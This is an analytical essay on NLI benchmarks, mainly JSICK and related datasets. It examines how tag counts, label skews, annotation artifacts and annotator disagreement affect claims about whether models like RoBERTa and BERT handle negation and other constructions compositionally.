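The high score on negation is unlikely to be chance. The overall figures imply an accuracy of about 89.2% on pairs without a negation tag, which is 4.7 points lower than on pairs with one, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.9. Accuracy is also about 3.5 points higher on pairs tagged for numerals than on the remaining pairs, but the overlap with negation may explain much of that.

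Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Quantification, conjunction and passives are within 0.6 points of each other, well inside the margin of error. None of the scores on anaphora, disjunction and additive particles is clearly below the rest, though Yanaka and Mineshima describe them as comparatively low. The model got 11 of the 13 additive-particle pairs right, and one more correct answer would have raised that score to 92.3%, above the average for the whole test set.

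These standard errors are probably too small, because the formula treats the pairs as independent and many of them share sentences. The training and test sets probably share sentences too. The training set contains pairs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, most of which reuse the same sentence about children playing in a yard, and many of the missing numbers belong to the development and test sets. A test sentence can therefore also appear in a training pair. This makes 90.3% weak evidence of systematicity, because many of the "new" combinations closely resemble ones in the training set.

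### Why negation looks easy

Accuracy on a tag is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of labels among its pairs. Yanaka and Mineshima don't report labels by tag, but they can be counted from the released data. Of the 45 negation pairs in the two runs of training data, 31 are contradictions, 14 are neutral and none is an entailment. Contradictions make up only 16.5% of the whole training set. 内田 and 南條 (Uchida and Nanjo), in *否定表現を伴う文における自然言語理解の性能検証*, object that the labels of JSICK's negation pairs are skewed and that simple rules can solve the pairs, so the dataset doesn't really test how negation changes meaning.

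The 45 pairs support this. A rule that answers "contradiction" if people rated the two sentences at 3 or more out of 5 for similarity, and "neutral" otherwise, gets 41 of the 45 right (91%) without identifying what the negation applies to. The rule isn't directly comparable with RoBERTa, because it uses human ratings and its cut-off suits these particular pairs. Still, a model that could detect a "not" and estimate whether two sentences describe the same scene would probably score about as well on negation as RoBERTa did, so RoBERTa could have reached its 93.9% with or without composing meaning.

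RoBERTa's errors across the whole test set also suggest that it relied on similarity. It recognised 97.9% of the contradictions in the top similarity band, from 4 to 5, but only 37 of the 83 in the band from 2 to 3. For neutral pairs, it was correct on 67.7% in the top band and 97.8% in the band from 2 to 3. One would expect this pattern from a model that labels unrelated sentences neutral and predicts contradiction mainly when two sentences are alike. It isn't proof of a shortcut, though, because some of the dissimilar contradictions and similar neutral pairs may be difficult because their labels are debatable.

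In the hypothesis-only test, RoBERTa saw only the hypotheses and scored 62.9% on JSICK, where about 62% of the labels are neutral. Its average recall was 33.3%, where recall is the share of pairs with a given label that the model labels correctly. A model that always answers "neutral" would have the same average, because its recall would be 100% for neutral and zero for the other two labels. So RoBERTa apparently learned nothing from the hypotheses except which label was most common.

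XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual encoder, had a lower accuracy in the same test, 56.1%, but its average recall was 51.2%. A model whose answers were unrelated to the correct labels would have an average recall of 33.3%, because its recall for each label would equal the share of pairs to which it gave that label, and the three shares add up to 100%. XLM-RoBERTa must therefore have found clues in the hypotheses, and negation is an obvious candidate. Yanaka and Mineshima go too far when they conclude from the low accuracies that JSICK doesn't allow predictions from hypotheses alone. The accuracies didn't reveal the clues because a model that used them lost some of the correct answers it could have got by always answering "neutral".

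### Why 533,000 pairs did worse than 5,000

JSNLI is a machine translation of SNLI, a large English dataset also built from image captions. RoBERTa trained on JSNLI's 533,000 pairs was 94.3% accurate on the JSNLI test set but only 53.8% accurate on JSICK. With roughly 5,000 JSICK pairs for training, it reached 90.3% on JSICK.

The JSNLI-trained model had an average recall of 69.3% on JSICK, which together with the accuracy shows where it went wrong. Let $r_E$, $r_C$ and $r_N$ be its recall for entailment, contradiction and neutral. Weighting them by the share of each label in the test set gives

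$$0.221\,r_E+0.162\,r_C+0.617\,r_N=0.538,\qquad \frac{r_E+r_C+r_N}{3}=0.693.$$

Recall cannot exceed 1, so $r_N$ must be between about 0.31 and 0.35. The model correctly labelled only about a third of the pairs that JSICK's annotators had marked neutral, and labelled the rest as entailments or contradictions. Its recall on actual entailments and contradictions averaged close to 90%.

The most likely explanation is that SNLI and JSICK differ in what counts as neutral. SNLI's writers produced contradictions by describing something definitely false of a photograph, so a sentence about a different scene could count as a contradiction. JSICK contains many pairs about different scenes, and its annotators usually labeled them neutral, as with "A lone biker is jumping in the air" and "A man is jumping into a full pool". The annotators were also told to assume that both sentences described the same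 situation, but they evidently did not treat every mismatch as a contradiction.

Yanaka and Mineshima take the result to suggest that the quality of training data matters more than the quantity for learning linguistic phenomena. But quality is probably not the main problem with JSNLI, because adding its translated pairs to JSICK's raised the score of the smaller XLM-RoBERTa-base by almost ten points. That model scored 51.0% on JSICK after training on JSNLI alone, 78.5% after JSICK alone and 88.1% after both. A few thousand JSICK pairs seem to have taught it which pairs count as "neutral", after which it could benefit from the JSNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large, which was already doing well, fell slightly to 89.0% with both.

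Changing the training data also changed the ranking of the tags. RoBERTa did best on negation after training on JSICK, but negation was one of its worst tags after training on JSNLI. The test pairs and the architecture were the same, so neither ranking shows which constructions are inherently difficult for this kind of model.

### The same pairs in four languages

Other researchers had already translated SICK into Dutch and Portuguese. Yanaka and Mineshima fine-tuned multilingual BERT, an encoder that handles many languages, on each version separately. For Japanese they report results with both the original English labels and the new Japanese ones:

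| Version | All pairs | Negation | Numeral | Quantification | Passive | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.6% | 90.3% | 87.9% | 86.0% | 87.6% | 84.7% |
| Dutch | 86.2% | 89.3% | 85.8% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| Portuguese | 85.0% | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Japanese, English labels | 85.2% | 90.7% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 86.2% |
| Japanese, Japanese labels | 89.2% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

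The two Japanese rows use the same sentences and the same encoder, so the four-point difference between them must come from the labels. That difference is larger than the 1.6 points between English and Portuguese. The scores therefore don't show that BERT understands Japanese better than English, even though Japanese looks easiest.

It's also unclear what the row with English labels measures. Yanaka and Mineshima describe it as an evaluation against the English labels, but their breakdown of its errors adds up to 1,088 entailments and 797 contradictions. Those are the Japanese totals; the English test set has 1,414 and 720. The model may have been trained on English labels but tested against Japanese ones, in which case some of its "errors" were correct under the English labels.

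The tags in all five rows come from the Japanese sentences, so the columns are only a rough guide to constructions in the other languages. For example, a Dutch pair with no "and" can count as a conjunction pair because the Japanese translation contains *to* in the sense of "with". Negation has the highest score of the five tags in every row, as expected if the skewed labels carried over from the English original. Dutch passives score 3.2 points below English ones, but this doesn't establish that they are harder. With 695 pairs in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 if the two sets of answers are independent.

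## What tag counts show about coverage

Yanaka and Mineshima also ran JSICK's tagging program on the test sets of two other Japanese datasets, JSNLI and the Japanese Realistic Textual Entailment Corpus (JRTEC), which consists of hotel reviews.

| Tag | JSICK (4,927 pairs) | JSNLI (3,916 pairs) | JRTEC (3,885 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 30.7% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Negation | 23.1% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
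| Quantification | 15.1% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Anaphora | 14.2% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Passive | 14.1% | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| Conjunction | 13.0% | 23.5% | 3.5% |
| Disjunction | 8.7% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Modal | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Additive particle | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

JSICK has the largest share for six of the nine tags, which makes its scores for those tags more precise. If a model gets 90% of negation pairs right, the standard error is 0.9 points on JSICK's 1,140 negation pairs but 3.7 points on JSNLI's 66. JRTEC has only 935 tags in total, so at least three quarters of its pairs have none of the nine tags. A model could therefore score well on JRTEC while handling most of the tagged constructions badly.

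Yanaka and Mineshima also describe JSICK's tags as "well balanced", which is harder to accept given that 1,513 pairs have numerals and 13 have additive particles. JSICK's lead in disjunction is doubtful too, because many of those tags come from words like "someone". The table also doesn't show how often a construction affects the label. JSNLI has almost twice JSICK's share of conjunctions, but in most of those pairs the conjunction may not affect the label.

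### Constructions that make no difference

SNLI, the English original of JSNLI, has a conjunction in about 30% of its pairs. In *CONJNLI*, which introduces a dataset of conjunction tests, Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020) took a random sample of 100 such pairs and found that 72 had the same conjuncts (the phrases that "and" or "or" joins) in the premise and the hypothesis. For example, "Man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" becomes "Man and woman are sitting". A model only has to recognise that the sentence stays true without "on the sidewalk", and the label would be the same if "children" replaced "man and woman" in both sentences.

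If the sample is typical, the conjuncts change in about 8% of all SNLI pairs, or almost 50,000. A model trained on SNLI therefore gets many examples of changing conjuncts, but they vary little. Saha and colleagues found almost no non-Boolean uses of conjunction. One of the few is "A total of five men and women are sitting", which contradicts "A total of 5 men are sitting".

Negation raises a similar problem. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) used a program to find negated sentences in three English datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE, a collection from the early entailment contests. They then read 100 pairs with negation from each dataset and counted a negation as unimportant if removing it would not change the label. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a shirtless man performing with a baton,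 and the hypothesis mentions only the man and what he is doing with the baton. The label is entailment, and removing the negation in "shirtless" would not change it.

| Dataset | Sentences with negation | Unimportant, all labels | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 7.2% | 76% | 77% | 75% (one label, "not entailment") | 75% (same label) |
| SNLI | 1.2% | 48% | 38% | 24% | 93% |
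| MultiNLI | 22.6% | 52% | 78% | 24% | 83% |

Negation is rare in SNLI, probably because captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, but MultiNLI has around 200,000 negated sentences. A model that handles negation badly after training on MultiNLI therefore didn't lack examples of it, though only about half of the negations in the sample affected the label.

*An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examined eight more datasets. Only one, QNLI, is an inference dataset, and its task is to decide whether a text answers a question. The study found negation in 8.7% of QNLI's sentences, against 22.6% to 29.9% in reviews, conversations and books, and concluded that such datasets underrepresent negation. But QNLI's passages come from Wikipedia, where the 2020 study had also found negation in 8.7% of sentences, so QNLI seems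 to have about as much negation as its source.

For a test of composition, it matters more how many pairs have a label that depends on negation. Hossain and colleagues read all 852 QNLI validation pairs with a negation and judged it unimportant in 97.7%, which leaves about 20 pairs where it matters. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on QNLI and measured its F1, a score that reaches 1 when every answer is correct:

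- On pairs without negation, it scored 0.93.
- On pairs with negation, it scored 0.91.
- On pairs where the negation was unimportant, it scored 0.92.
- On pairs where the negation was important, it scored 0.67.

A researcher with only presence tags would see the first two scores and conclude that negation hardly affects RoBERTa's performance. The 0.67 is imprecise because it comes from only 20 pairs, and those pairs may be difficult for other reasons. But RoBERTa also did worse on important negations than on unimportant ones in the four other datasets that had both, so the drop is unlikely to be specific to those pairs.

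### Negation as a clue to the label

A hypothesis-only baseline can show that the hypotheses contain clues to the label, but its score doesn't identify them. To find the clues, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how closely each word $w$ is associated with each label $c$, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

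The result is zero if the word is no more common with that label than overall, and positive if it is more common. The same calculation works for tags. Of the 45 JSICK negation pairs whose labels were counted earlier, 69% were contradictions, compared with 16.5% of the whole training set. The fraction is therefore about 4.2, which means a pair with a negation tag was roughly four times as likely as an average pair to be a contradiction.

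Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction in SNLI and MultiNLI, probably because crowd workers had to write one hypothesis per label for each premise, and adding a negation is a quick way to write something false. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose that the premise didn't mention, such as selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family".

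To measure how well such habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%. Negation can explain only part of the classifier's accuracy. None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in either dataset appeared in more than 7.6% of the contradictory hypotheses, so the classifier must have used many clues.

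They then split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which this classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. This suggests that the model relied partly on the same clues. But it can't have relied on them entirely, or it would have got nearly all the hard pairs wrong.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing words such as "no" across the labels rather than deleting the easy pairs. Deletion wouldn't solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contained "no", for example, would make "no" a clue that the label was not contradiction.

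The link with contradiction also makes the important negations a weaker test. In MultiNLI, dropping the negation changes the label in 76% of the sampled contradictions but in only 22% of the entailments. A model that predicts "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will therefore get many of the important cases right. Entailments that depend on a negation are a better test. For example, SNLI's annotators judged that "A fighter jet plane is landed outside" entails "The fighter jet plane is not moving", which such a model would wrongly label a contradiction.

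### Tagging what the label depends on

Annotators can avoid some of these problems by tagging a construction only when the label depends on it. An early set of tags for MultiNLI, described in *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017), did this only in part. The tags come from a competition for models that convert each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. The organisers assigned 13 kinds of tag to 1,000 sentence pairs, using keyword searches where these were sufficient and tagging by hand otherwise.

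MultiNLI's tags follow different rules. A pair gets the negation tag if either sentence contains a negation, but it gets the active/passive tag only if the voice changes between the premise and the hypothesis. The quantity and time tag applies if understanding the pair requires reasoning about quantity or time. The quantifier tag depends on a list of 15 words that includes "some" and "no" but not "all" or "every". The active/passive tag covers only 2% to 3% of pairs, but this doesn't show that passives are rarer in MultiNLI than in JSICK, which counts any passive.

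Nangia and colleagues report scores on each tag for genres that were in the training data and genres that weren't. A leading model, by Chen and colleagues, scored 75% and 72% respectively on negation, 74% and 77% on quantifiers, and 88% and 91% on active/passive. It scored only 33% and 46% on quantity and time, but at most a few dozen pairs had that tag.

Nangia and colleagues suggest that attention within each sentence helped models identify the scope of negation. The scores only weakly support this. Chen's model beat the baseline by three or four points on negation, but by six or more on the full test sets. Two other models have the same score as each other on every tag despite different overall results, which looks like a copying error.

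#### TaxiNLI

Joshi, Aditya and colleagues (2020), in *TaxiNLI*, applied the stricter rule to 10,071 MultiNLI pairs. Their annotators gave a pair a tag only if a person would have to understand that concept to reach the label, so the word "not" wasn't enough. The 15 categories fall into three groups: language, logic and knowledge. Joshi and colleagues plotted the number of pairs in each category, and K, Sathe and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance*, later published counts, with some categories merged:

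| TaxiNLI category | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic (including active/passive) | 2,877 | 28.6% |
| Lexical | 2,724 | 27.0% |
| Causal | 2,353 | 23.4% |
| Relational, spatial, temporal or coreference | 2,038 | 20.2% |
| Quantifier, conditional or comparative | 1,791 | 17.8% |
| Factivity (facts that the premise takes for granted) | 1,648 | 16.4% |
| Boolean ("and", "or") | 1,601 | 15.9% |
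| Negation | 1,376 | 13.7% |
| World or taxonomic knowledge | 602 | 6.0% |

Numerals are missing because Joshi and colleagues found very few pairs that needed counting or arithmetic in a pilot study, and dropped the category.

TaxiNLI's figure for negation, 13.7%, fits the other evidence fairly well. The RepEval organisers found a negation in 21% to 26% of pairs, and Hossain and colleagues judged it important in 48% of their sample. Together, these results suggest that the label depends on negation in 10% to 12% of MultiNLI pairs. The definitions of negation differ, so the figures are unlikely to match exactly.

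Individual tags are much less reliable. Two trained, non-expert annotators tagged the same 600 pairs. Their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.226, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, they agreed on only about a quarter of the categories that either of them chose for a pair. This is low for data meant to explain individual errors, though Joshi and colleagues call it reasonable.

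Two sensible annotators can tag the same pair differently because they can reach the same inference label by different reasoning. In an example from K and colleagues, the premise is "I'm from New York" and the hypothesis is "I'm from Texas". The English annotator tagged the pair as needing world knowledge, while a Swahili speaker working from a good translation tagged it as spatial because the two places are far apart.

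Joshi and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, which scored about 85% and 91% on MultiNLI, and plotted accuracy by category. They also used a pair's categories and sentence lengths in a regression to predict whether BERT would answer correctly. Syntactic, negation and spatial tags were associated with correct answers, while conditional, relational, causal and coreference tags were associated with errors.

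That doesn't establish that BERT understood negation, because many of the negation pairs were contradictions and the regression didn't control for the label. In *LoNLI*, Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) point out that TaxiNLI may have inherited MultiNLI's clues to the label. They used templates to generate 363,000 pairs in which "not" isn't strongly associated with contradiction. Spatial reasoning had looked easy in TaxiNLI but was among the harder abilities on their pairs, so how difficult a category looks evidently depends on how people wrote the pairs.

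#### Adversarial NLI

For Adversarial NLI, crowd workers wrote hypotheses intended to make a particular model choose the wrong label, over three rounds with a stronger model each time. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2022) describes how an expert spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development pairs with a hierarchy of 40 tags. The expert applied a tag only if a person would need to understand the phenomenon to reach the label.

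One premise describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth as a politician and the elder brother of a novelist. The hypothesis is that he has a brother who was "a novelist and a politician". The correct label is neutral, but the model predicted "entailment". The pair is tagged for coordination because the label depends on whether both descriptions apply to the brother.

| Top-level tag | Examples of what it covers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
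|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Cardinals, ordinals, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Negation, coordination, comparatives | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | Coreference, names, family relations | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | Passives and word order, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning | Plausibility, outside facts | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

Much of the fall in numerical pairs probably comes from a change in source text. The third round used other kinds of text as well as Wikipedia, and in the paper's 2020 preprint, Williams and colleagues report numerical tags on 39.7% of the Wikipedia pairs and only 3.5% of those from fiction. Later models may also have learned to handle numbers, which would have made it harder to fool them that way.

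A second expert tagged 300 of the pairs again. The two agreed on 72% of decisions about top-level tags and 91% of decisions about lower-level ones. Williams and colleagues take 50% as the level expected by chance, but this is right only for tags that apply to half the pairs. If two people independently give a tag to a proportion $p$ of pairs, they agree by chance on

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

of them. For a tag on 5% of pairs, that is 90.5%. Many of the lower-level tags are rare, so 91% is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

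The scores by tag are also difficult to interpret. The preprint gives the average probability that each model assigned to the correct label, where random guessing would average 0.33. RoBERTa-large, the third round's target, averaged 0.52 on numerical pairs, 0.45 on both tricky and reasoning pairs, 0.44 on basic pairs and 0.41 on reference pairs. Its scores varied much more between rounds than between tags, falling on numerical pairs from 0.72 in the first round to 0.20 in the third.

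The creators kept only development pairs that had fooled the third-round model, so the third-round score had to be low. Scores from a dataset built this way can't show how often a model generally fails on negation or coordination. The tags are more useful for finding pairs where those constructions matter.

### Combinations that single-tag counts hide

Composition is about how constructions combine, so a test also needs pairs that contain several constructions. "Three pears were not eaten", for example, has a numeral, a negation and a passive. It can mean that three pears were left over, or that it isn't true that three were eaten. A model might handle each construction separately and still fail to work out these two meanings.

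Counts of single tags don't reveal whether a dataset contains such cases. Here are two invented datasets of 80 pairs each:

| Tags on the pair | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Negation only | 10 | 0 |
| Numeral only | 10 | 0 |
| Passive only | 10 | 0 |
| Negation and numeral | 10 | 20 |
| Negation and passive | 10 | 20 |
| Numeral and passive | 10 | 20 |
| All three | 10 | 0 |
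| **Total with negation** | **40** | **40** |
| **Total with a numeral** | **40** | **40** |
| **Total with a passive** | **40** | **40** |

A table of tag shares would show 50% for every construction in both datasets, even though dataset B has no pair with all three. Counting tags two at a time wouldn't reveal the gap either, since any two of them occur together in 20 pairs in each dataset. Joshi and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between TaxiNLI categories and took this as a hint that the categories are independent. In dataset B, the correlation between any two tags is zero, yet the three never occur together.

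For the Japanese test sets, one can estimate the number of pairs with all three tags by assuming that the tags occur independently. In JSICK this gives

$$4{,}927\times\frac{1{,}140}{4{,}927}\times\frac{1{,}513}{4{,}927}\times\frac{695}{4{,}927}\approx 49.$$

The same calculation gives about one pair in JSNLI and 0.1 in JRTEC. The estimate for JSICK depends on the assumption, since its single-tag counts are compatible with any number from 0 to 695. The assumption is probably wrong for negation and numerals, because the Japanese for "nobody" often triggers both tags.

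JSICK's nine tags allow 512 combinations. TaxiNLI's 15 categories allow 32,768, more than three times its number of pairs, so no dataset of its size could cover them all. A dataset designer has to choose which combinations to test, and can then check that the dataset includes them.

Even a count of JSICK pairs tagged for numerals, negation and passives wouldn't show how many pairs test all three together, because the program gives each pair the tags of both its sentences. A pair would get all three tags if its premise were "Two dogs are running" and its hypothesis were "The ball is not being thrown". The numeral is in one sentence and the negated passive is in the other, so the pair doesn't test how a model combines all three.

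## How far the human labels can be trusted

When a gold label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. This makes comparisons between tags unfair if wrong labels are more common for some constructions than for others. In SICK, many of the doubtful labels concern contradiction, and most of the contradictions seem to contain a negation, so label errors may lower scores for negation more than for other tags.

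### Whether "a woman" is the same woman

One SICK pair consists of "An Asian woman in a crowd is not carrying a black bag" and the same sentence without "not". The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same woman, but if they describe two women, both can be true and the pair is neutral. This confusion is likely with captions because they introduce everyone with "a", and a second "a woman" usually means a second woman. SICK's annotators had no pictures and no rule for deciding whether two sentences described the same person.

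The annotators judged the pairs in both directions, which makes some mistakes easy to find. Contradiction is symmetric, so if A contradicts B, B must also contradict A. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva (2017), in *Textual Inference*, found 611 pairs out of 9,840 that break this rule. In 603, one direction is labelled a contradiction and the other neutral. In the other eight, A is labelled as entailing B, but B as contradicting A. The researchers examined 108 of the 611 and traced 81 to unclear referents.

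Each annotator may have been logical, because different people judged the two directions. If half of all readers picture one woman and half picture two, the majority vote in each direction is random, and the two results will differ about half the time. Other pairs that are just as disputed will often get the same label twice by chance, so the 611 are probably only some of the pairs with this problem.

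Kalouli and colleagues also checked 1,513 pairs that annotators had labelled as entailments in one direction only, and judged 178 (12%) to be wrong. Most were plain errors, but a few were ambiguous. "Two bikes are being ridden by two people" may or may not entail "Two people are riding a bike", depending on whether the second sentence means the two people share a bike.

In a companion paper, *Correcting Contradictions* (2017), the same researchers repaired the asymmetric pairs by assuming that both sentences describe the same people and the same event. They applied this assumption only when each sentence describes a single action and the two are close in meaning. Under it, a sentence about a man getting out of a car contradicts one about a man getting into a car. They call this a "hard compromise" because it ignores the difference between "a" and "the", but without it they would have had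 to label nearly all of these pairs neutral.

The compromise can penalize a model for interpreting the scope of negation correctly. "A man is not playing a guitar" is usually read as being about a particular man, so another man may be playing. "There is no man playing a guitar" rules that out. A model that tracked this difference in scope would label only the second sentence a contradiction of "A man is playing a guitar". The same-man rule counts both as contradictions, so that model would be marked wrong on the first sentence, while a model that ignored scope would be marked right on both.

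Kalouli later joined a larger group to relabel the whole corpus (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*). They accepted the original label where enough of five logic-based programs agreed with it, and labelled about 3,100 pairs by hand over two years. They wrote guidelines for 15 kinds of problem but still concluded that a single label wasn't enough. For example, most people would infer "The woman is slicing a tomato" from "The woman is cutting a tomato", but a logician would object that she might be cutting it into cubes.

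Experts also disagree with one another. Hai Hu and colleagues, who built the inference program *MonaLog* (2019), re-examined about 400 pairs whose labels the 2017 corrections had changed, and found problems with roughly 100.

### New labels for the Japanese pairs

For JSICK, Yanaka and Mineshima recruited six annotators who had each answered ten test questions correctly, and collected three judgements per pair. All three annotators agreed on 70.1% of the pairs, and two agreed on another 29.5%. On the remaining 48 pairs, each chose a different label. The researchers used the majority label as the gold label after checking that it made sense, and chose the labels for the other 48 pairs themselves.

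They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65. This measure compares $D_o$, how often two annotators disagree, with $D_e$, how often they would disagree if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

When two annotators outvote a third, two of the three comparisons between annotators are disagreements, so the observed disagreement $D_o$ is about $0.295\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.005\approx0.20$. An alpha of 0.65 then implies an expected disagreement $D_e$ of about 0.57. Two annotators therefore disagreed on about a fifth of the sentence pairs, but would have disagreed on more than half if they had labelled at random.

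The same counts show how an individual annotator would score against the majority:

$$0.701+0.294\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.005\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx0.90.$$

RoBERTa's 90.3% on the test set is about the same as the annotators' rate of agreement with the majority label. The annotators' figure is slightly inflated because their own votes count towards the majority. Still, when a model scores this close to the annotators, a difference of a point or two between tags may only reflect how much the annotators disagreed about those pairs.

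Relabelling changed the mix of labels considerably:

| Label | SICK | JSICK | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2,857 | 2,179 | −678 |
| Contradiction | 1,459 | 1,620 | +161 |
| Neutral | 5,611 | 6,128 | +517 |

Yanaka and Mineshima attribute 242 of the label changes to neutral to grammatical differences between English and Japanese. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a person is cutting some mushrooms. The English plural "mushrooms" means more than one, but the Japanese noun *kinoko* in the premise can mean one or several, and the annotators disagreed about whether the hypothesis followed. The English and Japanese labels can both be right here, and a model that composes meaning should answer differently in the two languages.

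Grammar can't explain all the changes, because the neutral label gained more than twice as many pairs as grammar accounts for. Some changes probably correct mistakes in SICK. In another pair, the premise describes a person climbing a rock, and the hypothesis describes "one man" climbing a cliff. Yanaka and Mineshima explain the change from entailment to neutral by saying that English "man" can include women, while the Japanese word can't. But few English readers would infer "one man" from "a person", so the English label was probably wrong.

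The four-point gap between multilingual BERT's scores with the English labels and with the new ones is large compared with the gaps between tags. Seven of the nine tags have more than 100 test pairs. Of the 21 possible comparisons between those seven, only three show a difference larger than four points with the new labels, and all three involve negation. The new labels also changed the order of the tags. Conjunction rose from last of the seven to fourth, and disjunction fell from fourth to last, so which tag looks weakest for BERT depends on the labels used.

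### Disagreement that more data doesn't remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether collecting more judgements would reveal the correct label, as it should if annotators' disagreements were just slips. They had 50 annotators rate pairs from five datasets on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Disagreements often persisted as the researchers collected more ratings and varied the amount of context.

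Better instructions reduce disagreement between annotators but don't eliminate it. For *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave 100 pairs from SICK and SNLI to three groups of three students. One group had detailed guidelines covering problems such as unclear referents, and another had almost none. On pairs the researchers had judged clear-cut in advance, agreement was 76.7 with the detailed guidelines and 50.8 without. On controversial pairs, it was 52.5 with them and 38.9 without.

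Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels per pair for a dataset called ChaosNLI. For SNLI and MultiNLI, they chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The spread of the 100 labels has an entropy of

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$. It is 0 if everyone agrees and about 1.58 if the three labels are equally popular.

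In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on these pairs. The accuracy of the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, fell clearly as entropy rose. But if only 45 of 100 people choose the majority label, the average person would also be marked wrong 55% of the time, so the drop doesn't show that ambiguity confuses the model more than it confuses people.

Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the model's errors on MultiNLI and found some room for interpretation in all of them. In one, the speaker thought that working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis says the speaker expected to like Liddy's "the best". The gold label is neutral, but the model and 66 of the 100 people chose entailment. The 40 errors are weak evidence that the model's real mistakes are rare, though, because the printed examples come from ChaosNLI,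 where almost any pair is open to dispute, and the paper doesn't report how many of the model's correct answers also left room for interpretation.

Replacing the original labels with the majority label from the 100 annotations changes 32% of the labels on the MultiNLI pairs. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy then rises from 57.7% to 67.5%, while one Mistral model's falls from 54.0% to 51.5%. These pairs are unusually contentious, so the labels in MultiNLI as a whole should be more stable.

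Negation and quantifiers don't seem to be the main source of the disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to find hypotheses in ChaosNLI with words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", which can make a position downward or non-monotone. Entropy was slightly higher for these hypotheses, but the type of monotonicity explained less than 4% of the variation between pairs. Even this small effect is uncertain, because about one in nine of the program's matches that Choi checked by hand contained no such word in the relevant sense. In "scare little children", for example, "little" only describes size. The result also covers only pairs that people had already disagreed about. Still, it suggests that a test built around "not" or "every" can have undisputed labels if it contains no vague words or unclear referents.

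### Finding label errors with language models

Annotators' votes can split because of mistakes as well as differences of opinion. Weber-Genzel and colleagues created VariErr in 2024 to separate the two. Four annotators labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a reason for each choice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that the same annotators judged all the reasons again two months later, under blind conditions. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had chosen it now rejected their own reasons. Removing these errors reduced the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. By the annotators' own later judgement, about one label in seven was a mistake, but many pairs still had more than one acceptable label.

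*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used four Llama and Qwen models to write reasons for every possible label and then score how well each reason supported it. The VariErr annotators had later rejected 31 of the 100 labels that the best set-up ranked as most doubtful. A random choice of 100 labels would have included about 15 rejected ones. The ranking is good enough for deciding which labels to recheck but not for deleting them automatically, though newer models may do better.

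Zuo and colleagues removed from VariErr the labels that the models had rejected, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the rest, and compared their predictions with the votes of 100 people on other ChaosNLI pairs. The F1 score was higher than with the uncleaned labels in all 24 comparisons, but the predicted distributions were further from the human votes in 23 of them. The cleaning seems to have made the encoders better at picking the most popular label and worse at predicting how many people would choose the others.

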